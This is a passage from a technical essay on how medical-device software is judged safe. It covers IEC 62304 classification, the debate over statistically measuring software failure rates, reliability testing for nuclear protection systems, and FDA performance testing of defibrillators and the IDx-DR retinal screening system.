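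A manufacturer can classify the parts of a program separately, so one dangerous part does not put the whole program in class C. It can put the code that controls the pump's motor in class C and the code that adjusts the screen brightness in class A, if it documents why a failure of the brightness code could not create an unacceptable risk of even a minor injury. The two parts must not interfere with each other. The IEC gives the example of running them on different processors that share no resources. Team-NB suggests that separate processes on one operating system are usually enough, and that testers should stress the system and check that the class C parts still work.

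The IEC also makes an allowance for software that was on the market before its manufacturer could show compliance with the current standard. The manufacturer may examine reports of incidents and near misses, analyse the risks of continued use, and produce only the missing documents that would reduce risk enough to justify the work. It must at least have records of tests on the complete software. Experience in use can therefore partly make up for missing development records, although the IEC does not ask the manufacturer to calculate a failure rate from that experience.

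### Is it reasonable to assume that software always fails?

The Johner Institute reports that some auditors still rely on the old 100% rule. One reply it suggests is that a single correct test result refutes the rule, because if the pump reads 10 as 10 even once, its probability of failure cannot be 100%.

Taken literally, this is correct, but the rule was not meant as an estimate. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions and helped write Team-NB's answers, told the Johner Institute's readers that the assumption "is used for the safety classification only", and not for judging whether a risk is acceptable in a risk analysis. On this reading, the IEC made the conservative choice not to let a manufacturer do less work on the grounds that its software was unlikely to fail. An engineer might similarly design a bridge for a heavy lorry in every lane without expecting such traffic.

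Two practical reasons support that choice. A manufacturer has to assign a class early in development, when there may be no finished program to test. And if a low failure rate justified a lower class, the manufacturer could skip some of the work meant to make the failure rate low.

Some practitioners apply the assumption more widely than Heidenreich would. Manchikanti, in *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, asked a forum whether it also applied to general software risk analysis. One member replied that manufacturers should always start with P1 set to 1 for software, then lower it by adding controls and testing them. He said it made no difference whether this meant the hazardous situation would always occur or the software would always have the defect.

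The distinction between a fault and a failure matters here because a fault can stay dormant. One passed test refutes the claim that a program always fails, but not the claim that it has a fault. Assuming that the fault is there is therefore easier to defend than assuming that the failure happens every time, but the IEC's rule is about failures.

Manufacturers can still rank software risks if they set the probability of every software failure to 1. Manchikanti quotes an IEC technical report that recommends focusing on severity and on "the relative probability of harm if a failure should occur". A wrong dose that staff would probably notice then ranks below an equally dangerous one that nobody would notice. But this method cannot distinguish a program that fails on one infusion in a hundred from one that fails on one in a million.

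### Software without hardware to protect against it

The assumption causes more difficulty for software that is not part of a machine. Team-NB describes a program that flips a medical image, so that a doctor mistakes the patient's left leg for the right and amputates the wrong one. The manufacturer cannot prevent this harm by disconnecting a motor or narrowing a tube. The Johner Institute objects that if the manufacturer assumes the program flips every image, the calculated risk will rarely be acceptable, even for a useful program that almost always works.

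This objection was strongest under the 2006 edition. The software would have been in class C, and the doctor's check of the image could not have lowered that. Since 2015 the manufacturer has been able to count health care procedures, such as a rule that surgeons confirm the correct side with the patient before operating. The Johner Institute still says that controls outside the software do not work for stand-alone software, but this goes too far given the IEC's current list.

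The objection is stronger outside classification. A manufacturer that assumed throughout its risk analysis that its software was certain to fail could not show that a better program reduced the risk. This is why the Johner Institute wants manufacturers to estimate realistic probabilities in the risk analysis, and why Heidenreich's distinction matters.

The Johner Institute also compares software failures with user errors. It argues that both are hard to predict, yet nobody would demand that manufacturers assume a 100% chance of a user error. But a participant in Manchikanti's discussion did recommend this, reasoning that an operator will make a mistake at some point. Such a mistake may be nearly certain over the life of a product, but a manufacturer cannot work out from that how many patients are at risk each year.

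### An estimate of one failure in a hundred uses

The Johner Institute suggests that a manufacturer "should be able to assume" a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use if it develops new software by recognised methods and its tests run almost all the relevant code. For software already proven in use, the institute suggests a figure at least ten times lower.

The evidence for this is thin. The Johner Institute cites published defect counts, including 1.4 critical and 23 non-critical defects per 1,000 lines of code in a safety-critical system. It also cites an estimate of 30 defects per 1,000 lines for Windows XP, or more than a million in total, yet Windows XP ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. The Windows example shows that a defect count is a poor guide to the failure rate.

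The Johner Institute also relies on a study by Gopinath and colleagues of hundreds of open-source Java projects. From their results, it expects tests that run 80% of a comparable program's statements to find about 70% of its defects. This estimate would help a manufacturer decide whether to write more tests. The manufacturer could not use it to derive a failure probability of 1 in 100 per use, because the missed defects could affect every infusion or almost none. The Johner Institute says that published data cannot prove that a particular program has achieved a given failure probability.

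Even if the figure were correct, it would be too high for the opioid pump. The Johner Institute recommends starting from the highest acceptable probability of harm and working backwards to the software. Suppose the manufacturer will accept one death in 10 million infusions and, as before, a quarter of the overdoses the software commanded would kill the patient if the pump had no flow limiter. The software could then command an overdose in at most four infusions in 10 million. If it failed in 1 infusion in 100, and only 1% of those failures were overdoses, it would command 1,000 overdoses in 10 million infusions, or 250 times the limit.

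The manufacturer would therefore need the flow limiter whether it assumed the software always failed or failed once in a hundred uses. Replacing a probability of 1 with a realistic one makes more difference when the harm is less serious and the acceptable failure rate is higher. In such cases a manufacturer could test the 1-in-100 figure directly. By the success-run formula, 299 simulated infusions without a failure would support it with 95% confidence, if the inputs were drawn at random from an operational profile and each infusion counted as a separate trial.

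## The argument that software failures can be measured statistically

The 299 simulated infusions would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 only if each one counted as a separate trial. Running 59 copies of a program on one recording of key presses did not count as 59 trials, because every copy would give the same answer. Some specialists in software reliability argue that 299 different inputs, drawn at random, are separate trials even though the program never changes. They include Littlewood, his City University colleague Lorenzo Strigini, and Peter Ladkin, who works for an engineering firm in Bielefeld, Germany.

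### Failing inputs and the operational profile

These specialists accept that software failures are systematic, so that a program has a fixed set of inputs on which it fails. But nobody knows which input will come next. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore combine the set of failing inputs with the operational profile, in which each input d has a probability P(d). A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to respond. The *probability of failure on demand*, p, is the total probability of all the failing inputs:

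p = sum of P(d) over every input d on which the program fails

Suppose a bedside monitor reports the oxygen level in a patient's blood in steps of 0.1%, from 0.0% to 99.9%, so its alarm program has 1,000 possible readings to handle. The alarm should sound at any reading below 90%. A rounding fault makes the program treat 89.7%, 89.8% and 89.9% as 90%, so the alarm does not sound at those three readings. The program handles the other 997 correctly.

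Those three readings might be rare on a surgical ward, where most patients have healthy lungs, but many patients on a ward for chronic lung disease might have readings around 90%.

| Profile | Chance of 89.7 | Chance of 89.8 | Chance of 89.9 | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings equally likely | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Surgical ward | 0.002% | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
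| Lung ward | 3% | 3% | 4% | 10% |

The alarm runs the same code in every row, but it fails a thousand times as often on the lung ward as on the surgical ward. The program gets 0.3% of possible readings wrong, and that would be its failure rate only on a ward where every reading was equally common.

With 1,000 readings, a tester could try them all. This is sometimes possible even for larger programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores could test all 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings in less than a day. Most programs have far more possible inputs than that, so testers have to take a sample.

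### Random inputs as trials

If a tester draws readings at random from a ward's profile, each one has the same probability, 1 − p, of getting a correct response. Each reading is therefore a Bernoulli trial, like the test of one latch, and the success-run formula applies with R = 1 − p. Chance determines which reading the program receives, whereas in the latch test it determined which latch the tester picked.

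Fifty-nine readings without a failure would again support a claim of 95% reliability with 95% confidence. If the tester drew them from the lung ward, where the true reliability is only 90%, the program would pass all 59 only about 0.2% of the time. If the tester drew them from the surgical ward, the program would pass all 59 about 99.4% of the time. The claim would be true of the surgical ward, but the test would not have measured reliability in the lung ward.

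On average, the first failure comes after 1/p demands, which is 10,000 readings on the surgical ward and 10 on the lung ward. The process is memoryless, which means that a run of successes does not bring the next failure any closer. After 5,000 correct responses on the surgical ward, the expected wait is still 10,000 readings.

The formula also requires independent trials. A patient whose reading is 89.8% now will probably have a similar reading a second later, so 59 readings taken from the same patient at one-second intervals would be closer to one trial than to 59. The tester would need to take readings from different patients, or at times far apart.

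Ladkin and Littlewood add that someone must detect every failure. This is easy for the alarm, but a tester running thousands of cases needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which engineers call a *test oracle*. Inputs can also include timing. One of the Therac-25 overdoses depended on how fast the operator typed, so a test that used the same keystrokes at the wrong speed would have missed the fault.

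### Whether a deterministic program can have a failure rate

In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Littlewood (2015) answered engineers who thought that deterministic software had no reliability to measure. He agreed that its failures were systematic, but pointed out that nobody can predict with certainty when the outside world will next supply an input that causes one. He concluded that the failures form a random process even though the program is deterministic.

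Nick Tudor, a consultant on safety-critical software, objected that in this case only the environment was random. He argued that the program either worked or did not, so it had no reliability of its own. Littlewood then suggested speaking of the reliability of "a (software, environment) pair".

This wording fits the alarm example, where the 0.01% rate describes the program as used on the surgical ward, not the program alone. Hardware failure rates also depend on where the hardware is used. A latch that lasts for years on a quiet ward may break within months in an emergency department where staff slam it shut, but engineers still measure the reliability of latches. Tudor's objection is a good reason to state where a failure rate applies, but it does not show that software has no failure rate.

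### The exchange of 2022

Tudor returned to the subject with Dewi Daniels, another software safety consultant, in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is generally the same on every run. They call the use of Bernoulli trials for software "fundamentally flawed".

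Two replies to Daniels and Tudor followed within months. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, addressed their examples one by one. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, argued that Daniels and Tudor had confused three problems: using a sound method badly, choosing a model that does not fit the system, and having too little evidence for the reliability required.

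#### A counter that fails on run 65,536

In one of the critics' examples, a program adds one to a stored count each time it runs. The count can go no higher than 65,535, so the first 65,535 runs succeed, but on the next run the count wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. A tester who put 65,535 successes into the formula would claim, with 95% confidence, that the program failed less than once in about 22,000 runs, even though the next run would fail. Daniels and Tudor point out that most programs, unlike a coin, have a memory.

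Ladkin agrees that these runs are not Bernoulli trials, but replies that the critics never said what a trial was. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and a definite outcome, so the tester should reset the program's memory before each one. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and returns to its initial state after each shutdown command. If the counting program also reset itself after every run, its count would never get near 65,535, and the fault would never cause a failure.

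This answer works only if the device also resets in use. If a hospital leaves a monitor switched on for months, a tester who resets it before every trial will miss the fault. The tester could instead start each trial from a randomly chosen count. If every count were equally likely when a demand arrived, the probability of failure would be 1 in 65,536, and the tester would need about 196,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding the fault. So consecutive runs can be the wrong thing to count, but the program still has a failure rate.

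Some programs that use their memory can still be tested statistically. Ladkin and Littlewood describe one that stores a series of temperatures to work out whether something is heating up too fast. If the program starts afresh each time, the tester can treat the whole series as a single input. Littlewood and Strigini say they explained how to handle stored state in work for the European Space Agency in 1997, and that other models allow the probability of failure to vary.

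#### A fault on 29 February

Another of the critics' programs cannot handle leap days. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor say that an observer would have been highly confident in it until then.

Ladkin doubts that any statistical model would justify this confidence. The date is one of the program's inputs, and the observer has seen only past dates, so future dates lie outside the profile that the observer sampled. Littlewood and Strigini call this omission a "textbook mistake" and say that the test should have sampled all the dates on which people would use the program.

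A tester can try different dates by setting the computer's clock. In an ordinary four-year period, one day in 1,461 is a leap day, so about 4,400 dates drawn at random would give a 95% chance of including one. The leap-day example therefore shows that the observer took a bad sample. But the fault would stop every copy of the program on the same day. A hospital with 300 affected monitors would lose them all at once, and the average failure rate would not show this risk. Ladkin says that engineers usually try to separate the parts of a program that depend on the date and analyse them without statistics.

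#### Hidden modes and attackers

Daniels and Tudor argue that a program may work normally for years before something puts it into a mode in which it stops doing its usual job. Some programs have such modes for maintenance or updates. Others contain jokes left by their programmers, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, which a user opened with an obscure series of keystrokes.

Ladkin and Littlewood had raised the same problem themselves. A supplier's records of normal use will usually leave out the maintenance mode. If the inputs that trigger it turn up from time to time at a new site, the program will fail there more often than the records suggest. They therefore insist that the inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the records, since even a very similar distribution could include the inputs that trigger the maintenance mode.

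Ladkin replies to the critics that if the trigger arrives by chance, its probability is part of the failure rate. He accepts that modelling is difficult when the trigger does not arrive by chance. This difficulty matters most with attackers. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden functions that an attacker sets to run under conditions the attacker chooses. An input that causes a failure might arise once in a billion ordinary demands, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time, so there may be no stable rate to measure. That is a reason to treat security separately, but it does not invalidate a rate measured for accidental failures in ordinary use.

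#### Inputs that nobody knows about

The critics also argue that a program's environment keeps changing and that it is very hard for engineers to identify every part of that environment that affects the program. They cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed catastrophically when operating conditions changed from those of Ariane 4.

Ladkin gives a similar example. Experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signal (GPS) in part of the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working, although its manufacturer said it did not use GPS. One small component turned out to rely on GPS for timing. Thousands of successful tests on land with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

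Ladkin concedes that unknown inputs make a measured reliability misleading. He adds that they undermine other kinds of safety evidence too, so developers have to identify all the inputs anyway. This is true, but it does not help a tester decide when the list is complete. The radar did have a failure rate, but it depended partly on how often ships lost the GPS signal, so a tester who didn't know the GPS signal was an input would have measured a different rate.

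#### One long run or many short ones

Daniels and Tudor also compare running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. Both give a million hours of operation, but the short runs provide no evidence that a program will work for two hours.

Ladkin restates this in terms of trials and sees no important difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. He is right about programs that reset after every demand. For programs that run continuously, he recommends the *Poisson process*, which models failures per hour instead of per demand. But the simple version of that model assumes a constant failure rate, and a program that gradually fills its memory would not have one. One-hour runs would never reveal the problem. The critics' objection therefore holds for software that runs for long periods, unless the tests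 last as long as the runs in actual use.

Their last example is weaker. They note that faults cluster, with about 80% of the components in one numerical library having none. Ladkin does not see how this affects the method. The formula uses only the total probability of the failing inputs, so it makes no difference whether they come from ten faults in one component or one fault in each of ten. Clustering helps in deciding where to look for more faults.

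The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing from one use to the next. Ladkin accepts that engineers cannot just take the required number of runs from a table and assume it applies to their software.

### Relying on the record of good practice

Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on careful development, above all on *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company makes a tool for this. As evidence that careful development works, they cite nearly 30 years of experience with aircraft software developed under the standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. They report that no passenger aircraft has been destroyed in an accident attributed to such software failing to implement its requirements.

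Littlewood and Strigini find this record impressive but point out that citing it is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. To make that argument properly, the critics would have to show that most of the systems met their reliability targets and that following the standard was the reason. They could then estimate how likely the next system was to meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that airliners need, but they see no reason to give up measurement for systems with more modest targets.

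Both proof and statistical testing can miss unsafe requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, according to Daniels and Tudor, the flight control software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. A proof that the software met them would have succeeded, and a statistical test would have recorded every run as a success if its oracle had used the same requirements.

Ladkin describes a practical difficulty with judging software only by how it was developed, which he calls Michael's Problem, after a colleague. Michael's company makes sensors for industrial processes, and the software in them has not caused a failure in decades. The company wrote that software before the current edition of IEC 61508, and Ladkin reads the standard as requiring the company to rewrite it before anyone could use the sensors in a new safety-critical system. The new program would have better development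 records, but it might also contain new faults. Statistical evaluation would let the company use its experience with the existing software.

A failure rate also helps engineers decide what to improve. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails once in 100 demands and C once in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the program almost never fails will concentrate on C. But if the program fails once in 100 demands, it and the backup fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as C.

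Ashmore notes that assuming an extremely high failure rate causes similar problems. Manufacturers must assume that software always fails when they choose a class under IEC 62304. If engineers assumed this about the program, the program and its backup would appear to fail together once in 100 demands. They might then spend their time on a better backup even if the program was so reliable that C was really the weakest part.

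### IEC 61508 and DO-178C

The standards are as divided as the engineers. Despite the IEC's earlier denial that anyone could accurately predict the rate of systematic failures, Annex D to Part 7 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives a statistical method for assessing existing software from its record in use. The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level has its own range of acceptable failure probabilities. For systems that act on demand, Annex D links the levels to these numbers of demands without a failure:

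| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Demands needed for 95% confidence | Demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures come from the success-run formula, which requires about 3/p trials for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99% when p is small. The 300 demands for SIL 1 are the 299 infusions, rounded up. Annex D uses the strictest probability in each range, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood use the most lenient, so they need only a tenth as many demands.

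Annex D is advisory, and the IEC says that only people competent in statistical analysis should use it. Ladkin and Littlewood think it explains too little for anyone else to use it safely and is sometimes misleading. They describe a company that wants to use an operating system for a continuous safety function at SIL 3. The company claims that its logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure are more than enough. On Ladkin and Littlewood's lenient reading of SIL 3, 30 million hours would give 95% confidence, but the figure in Annex D is 300 million.

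Ladkin and Littlewood argue that one trial of an operating system is everything that happens between switching it on and shutting it down, including the order and timing of every input. Almost no such sequence will occur twice. They cannot see how the company could show that its future inputs would follow the same distribution as its logged inputs, so the 100 million hours do not support the claim.

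Tudor wanted the IEC to go further and remove the subject from the standard, or at least add a warning that not everyone considers the approach viable.

RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, took a different position in DO-178C. It warned that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. It also gave no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as a program's structure or how quickly testers find defects, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor describe this as a rejection of statistical techniques. But the passage they quote concerns predictions based on development data and does not mention counting failures on inputs drawn from an operational profile, which is a different method.

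Littlewood discussed a version of the same passage that ended "at the level required for this purpose". He thought this wording might mean that engineers could measure software reliability but knew the results would fall far short of what airliners need. On that reading, RTCA's objection applies to extremely low failure rates and would not rule out testing a device with a target of 1 in 1,000.

### Nuclear protection systems

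In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) "highly" recommends statistical testing for demonstrating the numerical reliability of computer-based safety systems. But it also tells inspectors that the case for the software should rest mainly on other methods.

ONR expects two kinds of evidence. Under *production excellence*, the plant's operator shows that the supplier specified, designed and tested the system well. Under *independent confidence building*, people outside the supplier examine the finished product, for example by analysing its code and running statistical tests. Both parts have to be sound, although strength in one may reduce what ONR asks of the other. Nuclear regulators from several countries similarly state, in a common position published by ONR, that an assessment cannot be limited to testing the finished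 code.

To claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, an operator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure. For 50% confidence, about 7,000 would be enough. ONR regards 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system.

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, shows why a modest target can be useful. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its software-based primary protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. A separate hardware system provided a second layer of protection, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Together they were meant to fail only once in 10 million demands, so nobody had to show that the software alone was that reliable. The combined figure assumes that a failure of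 one system does not make a failure of the other more likely.

Regulators and developers can disagree about how many tests to run. When EDF and AREVA sought approval for the EPR, a reactor design, they proposed 5,000 statistical tests on its protection system and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator. The regulator, ONR, said in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000. Under the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure support a claim of about 1 failure in 1,100 demands at 99% confidence, and 50,000 support about 1 in 11,000.

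The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that EDF's 2017 plans for the EPR at Hinkley Point C included 50,000 tests on the final version of the software. It also reports that when the university's researchers applied statistical testing to turret-control software, they found every fault that standard tests had found and some that those tests had missed. This suggests that random inputs can also be good at finding faults, but the evidence comes from one program and was reported by the institution that developed the method.

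EDF Energy's approach to ready-made devices also puts compliance with standards such as IEC 61508 ahead of statistical testing. Kuball (2024), in slides for the company, listed statistical tests among the ways to make up for gaps in a supplier's development process.

Nuclear protection systems suit statistical testing unusually well. Demands are rare, so one is unlikely to affect the next, and engineers have studied the possible emergencies for decades. ONR restricts statistical testing to systems that respond to demands. It also requires every test to start from the same state, and the tested system to have the same configuration as the one in use. An infusion pump would only partly meet these conditions. Reading a rate from the keypad is a demand with a clear right answer, and a tester could generate thousands of realistic entries. But delivering a drug steadily for two days is a continuous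 task, and a manufacturer would have to test it over runs of that length.

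## How the FDA judges learned software: lifecycle control plus measured performance

When software interprets a patient's heartbeat or a photograph of an eye, the FDA wants to know how often the answer is wrong and how uncertain that figure is. It does not require a pump manufacturer to report how often the pump's software misreads the keypad, but it expects the same kind of development records for both.

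Process assurance helps to show whether a program does what its designers specified, such as sending each result back to the right clinic. But a program can follow its specification perfectly and still miss a disease, so process assurance cannot show how often the output is right for patients. Manufacturers measure that on a sample of patients or cases, which is called *performance testing*. This division is implicit in what the FDA asks manufacturers to submit, and it is older than learned software.

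### Testing defibrillators on recorded heart rhythms

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device for treating people whose hearts have suddenly stopped pumping blood. It reads the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest and advises a shock only for certain rhythms, such as ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of beating. A shock may restore a normal rhythm in that case, but it could disrupt a heart that is already beating normally.

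The software can therefore make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of shockable rhythms for which the device advises a shock, and *specificity* is the proportion of non-shockable rhythms for which it does not. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, by three FDA scientists (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010), explains why a single accuracy figure would mislead. If most patients in a sample needed a shock, a device that shocked everyone would score well even though it could not tell the rhythms apart.

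In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended a separate goal for each type of rhythm, and national and international standards use the same goals. A defibrillator manual from Philips lists them with lower confidence limits and the number of recordings on which the company tested its own device:

| Rhythm | Right advice | Goal | Lower confidence limit | Recordings in Philips's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
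| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 87% | 300 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 67% | 100 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 97% | 300 |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | Over 95% | 92% | 100 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 88% | 450 |

The goals differ because the risks and benefits of a shock differ from one rhythm to another. The lower limits, at 90% confidence, allow for luck in the choice of recordings. If a device gives the right advice on a proportion p of n recordings, the limit is roughly:

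p − 1.28 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 180 correct answers out of 200, this gives 0.90 − 1.28 × 0.021, or about 87%. So a device that barely reached the goal for ventricular fibrillation would need about 200 recordings to reach the limit as well. For rapid ventricular tachycardia, where the heart beats dangerously fast, about 50 would be enough.

The rough formula breaks down when a device makes no mistakes, because it then puts the limit at 100%. The success-run formula covers that case. In a manual for one of its defibrillators, ZOLL reports the right advice on all 42 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation in children, with a lower limit of 93.1%. The success-run formula gives the same figure at 95% confidence, since 0.931⁴² is about 0.05. (ZOLL labels the limit as 90%, so its claim is slightly more cautious than it looks.)

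The recordings have to be independent, and Krauthamer and colleagues warn that several rhythms from one patient may resemble each other. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) allowed for this in studying a defibrillator that the Paris Fire Brigade had used on 285 patients. The device advised a shock in 94.9% of 692 analyses of ventricular fibrillation, with a lower limit of 93.7%. The study had only 16 analyses of normal rhythm, all correct, and reported a lower limit of 100%. By the success-run formula, 16 correct results out of 16 show only that the true rate is at least about 87%, at 90% confidence, which is well below the Heart Association's 97%.

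The probability of failure on demand depends on how common each rhythm is, as well as on the device's sensitivity and specificity. Krauthamer and colleagues take a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and apply it to patients from a hospital study, in which 23% of adults and 14% of children with apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. For adults, the chance of wrong advice is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 1%, or 3.1%. For children it is 2.3%, assuming the device reads their rhythms equally well.

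The Heart Association set its goals for signals free of interference, but rescuers disturb the signal when they move a patient or press on the chest. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a three-year review of defibrillators in Boston, which found a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 99.9%. Movement during resuscitation was among the main causes of error. The 81.0% also includes faint forms of fibrillation that the 90% sensitivity goal does not cover, so it does not show that the devices would have failed the Heart Association's test.

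None of these goals depends on how the software works inside. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* applied them to a neural network in 2023. When chest compressions continued throughout a five-second analysis, the network recognised 87.8% of ventricular fibrillation and 90.6% of asystole, missing the goals for both rhythms. Once compressions had stopped for one to two seconds, it met all four of the study's goals.

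### Heart monitors and separate test data

The FDA asked for both kinds of evidence in *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003), its guidance on monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat becomes irregular. It generally rated these monitors' software a "major level of concern", the highest of the three grades it then used to decide how much software documentation a manufacturer should provide. It also asked manufacturers to report the detection algorithm's sensitivity and specificity.

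Under the guidance, a manufacturer should not test an algorithm on the recordings it used to develop it. An engineer who adjusts an algorithm until it handles 500 recordings correctly may have fitted it to peculiarities of those patients, so its score on the same 500 could overstate how well it works on other patients. The rule matters more for learned software, because training fits the parameters directly to the data.

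At least three cardiologists should label the rhythms to give the test an oracle. The recordings should generally come from real patients. A manufacturer may use simulated recordings if a rhythm is too rare to find enough examples, but should provide statistical evidence that the rhythm is rare. The purpose is to have enough examples of each rhythm to measure how well the monitor detects it, even if a random sample of hospital patients would contain hardly any.

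### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR, made by the American company IDx, checks photographs taken in a family doctor's office for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

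Most of IDx-DR's diagnostic algorithm is learned software. IDx trained neural networks on more than a million small pieces of retinal images to recognise signs of the disease, such as bleeding. Another trained algorithm combines their findings to decide whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial started and kept IDx from seeing the results until the end.

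Ten clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these images without knowing IDx-DR's results, and the trial scored IDx-DR against their majority view. Partway through, the clinics began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough people with retinopathy.

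In the end, 819 people had both an expert grade and an answer from IDx-DR. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The main results, after adjustments that the statisticians had planned in advance, were slightly different:

| | Value the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
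|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues say that IDx-DR exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. This is clear for specificity, because the whole confidence interval lies above the target, but for sensitivity only the measured value does. The sensitivity interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial gives good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three-quarters of cases, but it does not rule out a true sensitivity of 82% or 83%.

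Another uncertainty comes from the 73 people who completed the trial but were left out of the analysis. Forty of them lacked a complete expert grade. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, still above 75%. IDx-DR gave no usable result for the other 33 because their images were poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the measured sensitivity to 83%, but that would be harsh because the FDA warns that patients without a result should have another test or see a specialist.

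An almost identical version of the system had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because novices took the photographs and partly because the experts had better images than the software did. In the laboratory, both had used the same images. Some of the difference therefore reflects a stricter standard of truth rather than the software performing worse.

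The FDA authorised a device that misses about one case in eight, whereas the opioid pump could command an overdose in at most four infusions in 10 million. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the FDA reasoned that later screenings would give more chances to catch a missed case. Earlier studies had also found that eye specialists examining patients directly detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. Because the tolerable error rate was so high, a trial with a few hundred patients could measure it.

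### The software documents filed beside the trial

The FDA put IDx-DR at the same "major level of concern" as heart monitors. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* lists a hazard analysis, software requirements, design specifications, a traceability record and a list of unresolved anomalies. IDx also described its tests of individual units, their integration and the complete system, and none of this documentation is specific to learned software.

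The FDA came close to stating the two questions in its classification order. It named "diagnostic algorithm failure" and "software failure" as separate causes of false results. It listed clinical performance testing and software verification among the measures against them, but did not say which measure addressed which cause.

A trial could not replace the software documents. Suppose that a fault in the server software attached one patient's result to another patient's record once in 10,000 examinations. A trial of 819 people would have only about an 8% chance of including even one such mix-up, and the effect on the measured sensitivity would be negligible. A reviewer who checked how the software matches results to patients might find the fault. But the reviewer could read every line of code and still not know whether the neural networks would find 87% of cases or 60%.

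The FDA requires both kinds of evidence for later retinal devices of this type. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the rules along with the FDA's full decision summary. Manufacturers must give a confidence interval for every performance measure, and must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. They must also test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera.

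To measure that variation, IDx had 24 people from the trial photographed ten times each, by three operators using two cameras. For 23 people, every usable set of photographs produced the same answer. For the remaining person, one answer in ten was different. The company reported 99.6% agreement. This suggests that small differences between photographs rarely change the answer, but repeated tests on 24 patients are weaker evidence than independent tests on 240. Each repeat also used new photographs, so the study does not show whether the software could give different answers to the same photographs, which matters for generative devices.

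### Later retinal devices

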